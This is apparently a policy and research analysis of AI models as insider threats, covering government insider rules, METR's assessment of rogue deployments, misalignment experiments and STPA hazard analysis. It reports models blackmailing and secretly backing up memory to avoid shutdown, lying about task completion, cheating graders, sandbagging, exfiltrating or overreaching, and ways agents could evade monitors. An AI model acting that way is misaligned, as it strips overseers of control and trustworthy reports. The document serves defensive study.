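- The Pentagon had put AI models on classified networks, including those at Impact Levels 6 and 7 of its scale for sensitive systems.
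- GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, had over 1.3 million users.
- Staff could build their own agents on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon had authorised those agents to work at Impact Level 5 with its most sensitive unclassified data.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.
- The military was reportedly using AI to identify and rank targets during live operations.
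- Pentagon data had reportedly gone into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

These are different models on different networks, so the list does not describe any single insider's access. An agency would have to list the access in each deployment before it could say what the model there might do.

The evidence for harmful action is weaker and comes mostly from experiments in which models leaked information, blackmailed people or sabotaged work. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to an official category of insider harm. A model that secretly reports its operator to outsiders might be committing a leak, and one that copies out its own weights might be stealing government property. They list covert privilege escalation and lying separately because these mainly widen a model's access or delay its detection. They acknowledge that a model's behaviour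 in an adversarial test doesn't establish how it will behave in use. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was a real case, though not on a government network.

The memorandum makes three recommendations:

1. Test each model adversarially, in conditions that resemble its actual job, to learn whether it can misuse its access and whether it tends to.
2. Monitor the model continuously after deployment, and promptly report and block harmful attempts.
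3. Adopt control measures that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both the tests and the monitoring, and keep strengthening them.

The third is the most useful for threat modelling because it assumes that the other two have failed. Pistillo and colleagues also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, and how to contain it, revoke its permissions and review the case.

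### The word "person"

Most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", and Pistillo and colleagues conclude that this leaves a gap in coverage for AI models. The gap is larger for some measures than for others. The 2012 minimum standards require agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, and monitoring software can record an AI agent's commands as readily as an employee's. Other standards assume that the insider is human. Agencies must gather information such as foreign travel reports, financial disclosures and polygraph results. They must also train employees with security clearances within 30 days of hiring them, and have them sign an acknowledgement that monitoring could produce evidence against them in a criminal case.

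Changing "person" to "person or AI system" throughout would therefore formally extend the rules to AI systems, but it would create duties that nobody could carry out. A better approach would be to define AI systems with authorised access as a separate class, with duties written for them and a named official responsible for each deployment. Agents would also need their own accounts so that investigators could distinguish their actions from an employee's.

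Pistillo and colleagues add that models may pose a greater risk than people, because insider programmes cover people but not models. Models may still be subject to ordinary software security, such as limits on their permissions, so this gap is a good reason to write rules for them but doesn't show how dangerous they are.

### Vetting, continuing review and exit

Paul Martin, who once headed the British authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, had already examined which personnel measures could apply to AI models. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".

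| Stage | Measures for people | Measures for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, before access | Checks of identity, qualifications and criminal record; security interview | Evaluation before deployment; checks of the model's documentation, reputation and training data |
| Continuing review, after access | Access controls, monitoring, reporting channels, investigation, discipline | Much the same, with decommissioning as the sanction |
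| Exit | Exit procedures | None |
| Foundations | Governance, leadership, risk management, security culture | The same |

Vetting applies to AI systems only by analogy. For example, an AI system has no criminal record, although Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as UK AISI could keep one.

Continuing review carries over to AI models much better. Most known human insiders turned harmful after joining, and a model's behaviour can also change after deployment. New data may affect it, an attacker may interfere with it, or well-meaning developers may gradually alter its instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". They warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less closely than the original system. An agency that gave the new version its predecessor's access without fresh tests would be relying on tests of a different system.

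Martin and Mercer also see limits to applying insider-risk rules to AI models. People judge each other's trustworthiness partly by whether they mean well, but this criterion is harder to apply to an AI system than competence or consistency. Attempts to measure models' personalities have had mixed results. Personnel security itself has little evidence behind it, so a measure may transfer perfectly to AI models and still not work.

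Their table has no exit procedures for AI because they thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile over being decommissioned, or to be able to do harm after removal. The second judgement looks especially doubtful now that agents at OpenAI have used key material left behind by an earlier run. An exit procedure should therefore revoke every credential an agent has held and remove the accounts, files and notes it created. The operator would have to automate this, since an instance may run for only one task.

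### A human and an AI insider compared

Suppose a capable employee and an AI agent do similar work for the same organisation, and both are hostile. Both start inside, so neither needs ATT&CK's Initial Access tactic. The table shows how their positions differ across ATT&CK's tactics.

| Difference | Easier for the agent | Harder for the agent | Often unnecessary for the agent | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
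| Number of copies | Discovery, Collection, Persistence | Stealth | | Attacker |
| Speed | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Stealth | | Attacker |
| Memory between tasks | | Persistence, Collection over long periods | | Defender |
| Breadth of access | Collection | | Execution, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Attacker |
| Knowledge of the organisation | Discovery | Stealth | | Unclear |
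| Physical reach | | Exfiltration, physical Impact | | Defender |
| Deterrence by punishment | Defense Impairment, Impact | | | Attacker |
| Legal responsibility | | Resource Development | | Defender before an attack, attacker afterwards |
| Testing beforehand | | Any tactic the tests cover | | Defender |

Many instances of a model can search different systems at once, and the attack can continue if the operator stops one of them. A human insider who wants help must approach colleagues, any of whom might report the approach. By contrast, METR found no agent at OpenAI that tried to alert a human. But instances need a way to communicate, which defenders can monitor. Defenders can also withdraw the model everywhere at once, whereas dismissing one spy does not stop the next one. An agency might hesitate to withdraw a model with over a million users, however. The chance that at least one instance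 succeeds depends on how closely their failures are linked, as the attack tree showed.

Speed helps an attacker finish before anybody responds. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* quotes a security vendor who doubts that staff investigating alerts by hand could stop an agent in time. The volume of activity also makes review difficult. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security company BeyondTrust, in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly 46,000 commands a day. If each command took ten seconds to review, checking them all would take 16 people working eight hours a day. Bursts of activity stand out against a human's usual pace, but they are less noticeable in an organisation full of busy agents.

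Limited memory is a handicap for an AI insider. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed secrets to a foreign state and concealed it for decades. He could remember what he had taken and what he had told people. To continue a similar plan after its task ended, a model instance would have to leave notes for a later instance, and the operator could find or erase them. The operator has this advantage only if it controls every place where agents can write, including shared ones such as OpenAI's software repository.

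Martin and Mercer point out that organisations choose AI partly because it can process large volumes of information, so wide access "goes with the territory". A broadly authorised agent can skip tactics that a human insider may need, such as expanding their access, which Edward Snowden had to do to collect as much classified material as he did. Running code is also often part of an agent's job, while many employees can't run their own code on a work computer. Operators can reverse this advantage by issuing an agent new permissions for each task, which is much easier than doing so for an employee. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), a security lead at the Department of Agriculture says he would not give an agent his own privileges.

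An employee gradually learns which alarms people ignore and which supervisor never reads the reports. Little of this is written down, so an agent may lack that knowledge. But an agent can quickly read every policy and network diagram it can access, and fine-tuning on the organisation's data may add to what it learns. Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data probably includes every known insider case. It is unclear who gains overall, but the operator can at least keep descriptions of its monitoring away from the agents it monitors.

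People can carry secrets out of a building. Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, kept classified documents and digital media at his home and in his car. An AI agent has to send data over a network or persuade a person to move it, so isolating a network is a stronger defence against a model than against an employee. Network isolation also makes it harder for an agent to damage equipment directly, but it protects less where people act on a model's advice. For example, a model that ranks targets could cause deaths without controlling a weapon.

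The threat of prison deters some employees, particularly from acts that investigators could easily trace to them. The nearest sanction for a model is decommissioning, but some of OpenAI's agents knowingly sacrificed their own runs, so an agent may be more willing than an employee to disable a security tool or delete data openly. A model that wanted to stay in operation might respond to the threat by hiding its behaviour. Martin and Mercer would instead aim deterrence at outsiders, by convincing them that attempts to manipulate an organisation's AI will fail. Defenders do benefit from models lacking some human motives, such as debt or resentment over a missed promotion.

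A model can't lawfully open a bank account or rent a server in its own name, so it needs a false identity or a person's help to acquire resources. But after an attack, there may be nobody to prosecute. Under the Pentagon's instruction, officials are to refer suspected crimes to investigators, but Martin and Mercer found no agreement on who is accountable for an AI system's actions. An operator should decide who is accountable before deployment, at least internally.

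Testing beforehand is the defender's clearest advantage. An employer can't put a job applicant through a thousand realistic temptations, but it can do so with a model, and Martin and Mercer think a well-resourced team might evaluate a model in a day. But a model that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users gave it one task, that rate would produce about 3,900 failures. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests. A hostile model that could recognise a test would have a reason to pass it, so testing is least reliable for Stealth.

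### Are the risks "functionally indistinguishable"?

In their abstract, Pistillo and colleagues apply this phrase to the risks, but in their conclusion they apply it to the models and human personnel themselves. The narrower claim, about risks, is reasonable if it refers to consequences. A stolen file does the same damage whoever took it, and it may not be possible to tell from a single log entry whether an employee or an agent was using the account. Similarly, in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth of the identity security company SailPoint says that when somebody uses legitimate credentials, he finds it very hard to distinguish malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

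The claim fails as a guide to defence. Four of the nine differences in the table favour the attacker, three favour the defender, and two are mixed or unclear. The attacker benefits from extra copies and speed as soon as the operator deploys the model, but the defender benefits from testing and limited memory only if it runs the tests and controls where agents can write. An agency that only enrolled its models in an existing insider programme would therefore face the attacker's advantages without gaining most of the defender's.

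An AI model may be closer to a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, than to a human insider. Lebanon24 summarises an article by a BeyondTrust expert, who argues that a hijacked or misled agent looks like a compromised service account working faster. Security teams already know how to limit such accounts and replace their credentials. But conventional software doesn't usually work around obstacles on its own or ask someone for more access, as an agent might. The service account is the better starting point for designing a model's permissions, but the insider comparison is more useful for deciding whether the model needs continuing oversight.

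### Government action since June 2026

No American rule or official guide published since the memorandum appears to name AI systems as insiders. CISA could have done so on 9 September, when it revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, and CISA gave no timetable for further revisions. SecureWorld reports that several security practitioners think the guide leaves out a more urgent problem, AI agents.

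On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act on their own. According to Lebanon24, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that could undermine controls, policies or human oversight. This definition describes a model acting as the adversary more precisely than the insider policy does. The practices include keeping logs that an agent can't alter and recording attempted actions that were refused.

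The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it "may also apply to deployers". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that this focus leaves out the victims. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The guidance's definition also excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. The word "unwittingly" in the insider policy would cover hijacked agents if the policy applied to AI. An agency that adopted both documents would still need to decide how to respond in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether the agent was hijacked.

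The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supports the Pentagon's insider-threat teams, has come closer to treating AI agents as part of those teams' work. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin in which the agency's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center reported that 44% of surveyed organisations could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

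In Congress, "insider threat" still refers to people who might harm an AI system. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats, espionage and other "personnel-related security risks". The defence bill the House passed on 22 July would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then.

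Two senators introduced a more detailed proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says it would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would have to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, and disclose any acute risk to national security within 72 hours. One sponsor says the aim is to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. But the incidents companies would have to report include exfiltration and sabotage affecting their models' security, so the bill might also require a company to report a model that copied out its own weights.

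## METR's assessment of means, motive and opportunity

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not keep a large one hidden or running once the company tried to stop it. METR also looked for evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve, whereas most threat models take the attacker's goal as given. It found that agents often cheated on hard tasks, but it knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

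### Scope and access

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the assessment, describes a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used them. METR combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and public information about how AI performs in real use. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Anthropic was the first company to allow this, so METR's evidence is deepest there.

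METR assessed whole companies, whereas developers usually assess a single model when they release it. By then the model may already have been working inside the company for some time. 80,000 Hours adds that transparency laws in California, New York and the EU apply only once a model goes on sale. Testing a model in isolation also leaves out the permissions it will have in use.

### Three conditions for an attack

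Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. For an AI model, these correspond to its capability, goals and access.

| Condition | In a threat model | What METR asked | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Capability | What could the agents do? | They could do long software projects but were weak at strategy and stealth |
| Motive | Goals | Would they attempt harmful actions? | They routinely deceived people or overreached on hard tasks |
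| Opportunity | Access, and the safeguards around it | Could an attempt succeed? | A small rogue deployment plausibly could |

Security teams already rate human attackers in a similar way. MITRE's Cyber Prep scheme describes an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and counts opportunity as part of capability. That suits outside attackers, but a deployed model gets most of its opportunities from its operator, so it is better to assess opportunity separately. Opportunity is also the condition an operator can change most quickly, since the operator can withdraw a permission in minutes but may need months to retrain a model.

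### Means and opportunity

The agents were strongest on work that is easy to check. METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Rein wrote 32 attack strategies, half of them effective, and the best models inside Anthropic scored close to chance at telling the effective ones from the rest. 80,000 Hours describes another case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of its four runs.

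As for opportunity, employees often let agents use the employees' own permissions, which can include starting jobs on the company's cloud computers. An agent could therefore get about as much computing power as the employee it works for. At Anthropic, that might be enough to run one copy of a frontier model. The model weights were harder to reach at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access. As of May, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that a skilled person could get past it far more easily than current models could.

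Keeping a deployment going is harder than starting one, because the agent must avoid serious mistakes for weeks. Suppose, hypothetically, that it has a 10% chance each day of making a mistake that leads to its discovery, independently of other days. Its chance of lasting 30 days is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the daily chance fell to 1%, this would rise to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so better stealth could sharply increase the chance that a deployment lasts.

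METR's reassuring finding about large deployments therefore depends on the current limits of agents' abilities, not on agents lacking a motive. That makes the finding more dependable for now, but it may not hold for long, because the companies are trying hard to make agents better planners. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, agents at OpenAI gained control of one of the company's research clusters, though OpenAI began stopping runs the same day.

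### Finishing a task, or getting a high score

METR's evidence on motive includes 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They come from public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness measures how much it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

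A collection of incidents can't show how often agents behave this way, but some tests give rates. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. Companies generally report much lower rates of cheating, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tasks.

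These results fit at least two goals. An agent might want to finish its task, or at least appear to, or it might want a high score from whatever checks the work. Both goals usually lead to the same actions, but a few incidents help distinguish them. One model obtained the answer key for its test, then made its own answer worse because a perfect score might look suspicious. That makes sense only if the model cared how somebody would judge the answer. In another incident, Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older model, but the account it had to use was out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found a different, free model online.

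The distinction matters to an operator because enough time and computing power give an agent less reason to misbehave if it wants to finish its task, but an agent that wants a high score may cheat whenever cheating is easier than the work. Training can produce either goal, because a model that fools its grader during training receives the same reward as one that solves the problem.

80,000 Hours considers extra computing power the most likely motive for a rogue deployment in mid-2026, because agents often have to finish a task before their allowance runs out. OpenAI's agents in July, most of which were trying to deceive a scorer, also fit the pattern of misbehaving for the sake of a task.

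### Avoiding replacement

The best-known evidence that a model might act to avoid being replaced comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model independently chooses harmful actions to achieve its goals. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations like these.

In the main scenario, as VentureBeat describes it, the model works as an email agent at a fictional company. The emails it reads show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Anthropic then varied the model's reasons for acting.

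| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The model faces replacement, and its goal conflicts with the company's | Blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1 |
| The model faces replacement by one with the same goal | Many models still chose blackmail |
| The goals conflict, but nobody threatens the model (a separate espionage scenario) | All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs |
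| There is no threat and no conflict | Mostly safe behaviour |
| The model also has instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage | Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% |

The version in which the replacement has the same goal is the most informative about self-preservation, because the replacement could pursue that goal just as well. Some models reasoned that "self-preservation is critical". Others distrusted the replacement, so they may have been protecting the goal more than themselves.

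In a more extreme scenario, an executive's life was in danger in a server room, and most models cancelled the emergency alert. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" (Nolan, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, 2025).

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, argues that such experiments reveal little about how models would behave in ordinary use. It compares the experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when experimenters unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to meet its goal, so it showed that models could produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. The paper also compares a model to an actor, whose performance as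 a gangster doesn't tell us how the actor behaves off stage.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. An earlier Anthropic safety report, quoted by Fortune (2025), found that Claude Opus 4 generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself but sometimes took extremely harmful actions when it had no ethical option.

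Anthropic's experiments did include comparisons in which models faced no threat or conflict. The models mostly behaved safely in these, so the harmful behaviour was a response to the situation and not just random error. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argues that the risk will grow as agents become more autonomous. That is a good reason to run the tests early, but a blackmail rate of 96% in these experiments doesn't predict the rate in real use.

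Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This complicates the objection, because an artificial setting may make a model look safer than it is. However, Claude decided for itself whether the scenario was real, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved like this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of agents using tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports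 the idea that it was playing a role. This should not reassure an operator much, because an agent playing a role can still send a real threat if it has access to a company's email.

### How later models behave

The problem appears to have gone away on the original test. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several developers. Every model clearly refused the espionage, and none carried out the blackmail, although some ran out of space before they finished refusing. The paper suggests a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

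A model can also do well on a test because it was trained on similar material. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour in other tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the original test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

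Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour also depended partly on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison between 55.1% and 6.5%, because here the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves.

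Lynch and colleagues also looked for misbehaviour in new simulated workplaces. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to comply with a shutdown but secretly backed up its memory files. This is more recent evidence of a model trying to preserve itself, though it is a single example from researchers who were looking for failures.

### Acting on a moral objection

The new scenarios also revealed a goal that the blackmail tests did not isolate, which was protecting another AI. In a simulated AI laboratory, researchers planned an experiment that some models considered harmful to another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although most intervened openly in some runs. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted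 the scenario until they found striking failures.

A separate experiment provides unusually good evidence of motive because it changed only the model's reason for acting. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the judges that this label would help train future models not to refuse. In another, they said the label "compliant" would be used to discourage compliance, so an honest answer would protect the refusals.

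Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when an honest answer threatened the refusals, but in only 16.7% when an honest answer protected them. The model evidently chose its labels based on the effects it expected them to have. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of cases under the original definition, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

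When one model reviews another's work, a shared objection to the operator's instructions is another reason both might fail together, even if neither wants to survive or gain power. More computing power would not remove this motive. A legitimate way to object or decline might help, but some Claude models still gave false labels when they could abstain.

### Gaining lasting power

METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. If many agents had been pursuing such power, investigators would probably have noticed some of them, because agents are still bad at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. The absence of known cases will become weaker evidence as agents learn to conceal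 their behaviour.

The actions alone can be ambiguous, since an agent might take extra computing power or credentials either to finish a task or as part of a longer plan to gain lasting power. Continued use of those resources after the task ends is stronger evidence of such a plan, because an agent that only wanted to finish the task would have little reason to keep using them. Operators could look for this continued use, although an agent might also leave something running by mistake.

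### Estimating the motive or assuming the worst

An operator can use this evidence to estimate its agents' likely motives, or it can plan for the worst case of an agent motivated to do harm, and the choice affects ordinary decisions.

| Situation | An operator that estimates motive | An operator that assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs out of computing power on a hard task | Gives it more, or makes it easy to report failure | Enforces a fixed limit, whatever the agent's reason for wanting more |
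| An agent reports success | Checks hard tasks most carefully | Treats every report as unreliable until something else confirms it |
| A similar model reviews an agent's work | Looks for topics on which both may object to their instructions | Does not rely on that review alone |
| Someone requests access to the weights for an agent | Weighs the need against the lack of known attempts to gain lasting power | Requires approval from two people |
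| An agent misbehaves | Looks for the cause in its task and training | Revokes its access and looks for anything it left behind |

Rein applies the pessimistic approach to the agent's reasoning and transcripts. If the agent may be an adversary, these are untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them need the same protection as other critical security systems. An operator that estimates motive would read the transcripts to learn what the agent wanted, but should still protect them because an altered transcript would corrupt the estimate.

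Estimating motive is useful mainly because it can help the operator remove a reason for misbehaviour. Better access controls may stop an agent from taking computing power, but they don't fix impossible tasks or training that rewards convincing lies. Estimating motive also helps the operator decide where to look first, and at present, that means hard tasks.

The assessment's weakness is that much of the evidence belongs to the developer. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and examine training data. Outside reviewers often get much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers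 changed no conclusions, but they could not check the company's evidence themselves. An estimate may also become outdated whenever the developer changes the training.

Assuming the worst avoids these problems, but an operator still has to decide what the worst case is. An agent whose goal is lasting power might target the weights, while one whose goal is a high score would attack the grader. A team that planned only for an attack on the weights could leave the grader unprotected, even though METR's evidence suggests the grader is the more likely target.

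An operator should assume the worst when it sets permissions that could lead to irreversible harm, such as access to the weights, and use estimates of motive to design tasks and decide which results to check most closely. At the companies METR assessed, that would mean requiring two approvals for access to the weights, even though no agent is known to have tried to gain lasting power, and putting most of the checking effort into agents with hard tasks and too little computing power.

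## A hazard analysis that needs no adversary

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to prevent accidents. A team can use it to study an AI agent without deciding whether the agent is hostile. The team will find causes of harm that an attack analysis tends to miss, such as a vague instruction or a reviewer with too little time. STPA will help much less against an agent that looks for gaps in its operator's safeguards.

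### How STPA works

STPA rests on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson set out in 2012. A system becomes unsafe when nothing keeps it within its safety constraints, the limits it must not cross. This can happen even if every part works as designed, whereas older methods usually trace an accident to a part that broke. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, chose the method for AI because its theory treats accidents as losses of control. In this sense, people can lose control of an AI system that has neither escaped nor resisted anyone.

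The worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any plan for a bombing. The team starts by listing losses, which are outcomes the agency can't accept, and hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

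The second step is to draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. A controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The agency's human supervisors can change the terms the agent looks for or take it out of use. They learn how well it is doing by sampling both chats it flagged and chats it didn't. They act on their beliefs about how the system works, which STPA calls a process model and which may be wrong.

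Next, the team considers how each control action could become unsafe. There are four ways:

- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it does harm.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It goes on too long or stops too soon.

For instance, the supervisors might take a failing agent out of use too late. In the last step, the team looks for loss scenarios, which are the reasons a controller would take an unsafe action or a sound command might not have its intended effect.

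One of the paper's scenarios would be hard to find by looking for attackers. The supervisors tell the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain word. The agent works out that this would swamp the agency's analysts with false alarms, so it ignores the instruction. The supervisors notice and force it to comply, and their correction makes it more likely that the analysts will miss a real threat.

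### The causes the paper identifies

Barrett and colleagues go round the control loop and list ways in which an AI system could cause each part to fail.

| Part of the loop | Causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| The controller's rules | Rules are missing, vague or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to stop it; they relax the rules after a lucky period without accidents; they react too slowly |
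| The controller's beliefs | People overestimate or underestimate the AI, miss a change in its circumstances, or take good behaviour in tests as proof that it has the intended goals |
| The AI system | It follows only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently or has its own; or it understands the purpose better than the controller and disobeys |
| Commands and feedback | Updates take too long; information is missing or false; the AI rejects a genuine command by claiming that it came from an impostor |

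The first two rows are mainly about people and institutions, which a threat model with the AI as attacker usually treats as victims or defenders. But in another of the paper's scenarios, the agent predicts which chats the supervisors will sample and behaves well only in those. STPA can therefore include a hostile AI without assuming one from the start.

The paper covers a single control loop, with human controllers and an AI system already in operation. It leaves out collusion between agents, malicious people and AI that changes its own training, so its table would be a poor guide to hundreds of agents cooperating through a message board. Barrett and colleagues don't compare STPA with other methods, claim that their list is complete, or address how to give an AI the right goals.

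A later study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), covers more than one controller. It analyses a coding agent inside a typical AI company, where a software engineer and a safety team can both stop the agent. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, then grouped these into about 30 types. In one type, the controller sees accurately what is happening, but the events don't match the controller's idea of a threat. OpenAI's staff were in this position in June 2026, when they found the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue. An ATT&CK mapping of that episode would record what the agents did, while an STPA analysis would also count the staff's decision as one of the causes. The company can correct that cause by telling responders what cooperation between agents looks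 like.

### An agent deletes a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old and duplicate records from its customer database, and the agent deletes the whole database along with its backup. An engineer set the task, and a platform team had given the agent its permissions and arranged the backups.

An STPA team would define the loss as customer records that the company can't recover. It would find at least two hazards: the agent can delete records that nobody has marked for removal, and one command can reach both the data and the backup. In the diagram, the engineer directs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the platform team controls what the agent may do. The database returns the result of each command to the agent, but the engineer gets only a summary at the end. The diagram alone shows that the engineer can't stop a bad deletion, because the summary arrives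 too late.

The agent's main control action is to delete records. The team would check it in all four ways.

| Way the deletion could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Duplicates remain, and staff send a refund to a customer's old account |
| Harmful when taken | The agent deletes records that are still in use |
| Wrong time or order | It deletes records before the backup has finished |
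| Wrong duration | It carries on after the duplicates are gone, or stops halfway and leaves orders without customers |

The second row could have several causes. "Old" might mean that a customer joined long ago or hasn't bought anything recently. The agent might believe it is working on a test copy. The platform team may have granted full deletion rights because narrower ones took longer to set up, and the engineer may have approved so many harmless deletions that they no longer read the requests.

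An attack analysis of the same event starts with the agent's access and an assumed goal, such as damaging the company or destroying evidence held in the records. The agent would need to find the live data and the backup (Discovery) and delete them (Impact). Passing the deletion off as a clumsy clean-up would be Stealth. The analyst would look for a harmful aim left by training or an instruction that an outsider had planted in a customer record. A discussion of what "old" means would probably not raise either possibility.

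The two analyses lead to partly different remedies.

| Remedy | Analysis that suggests it | Against a mistake | Against a deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "old" and label the live database | STPA | Works | Useless |
| Show the agent how many records a command will delete | STPA | Works if the number looks wrong to the agent | Useless |
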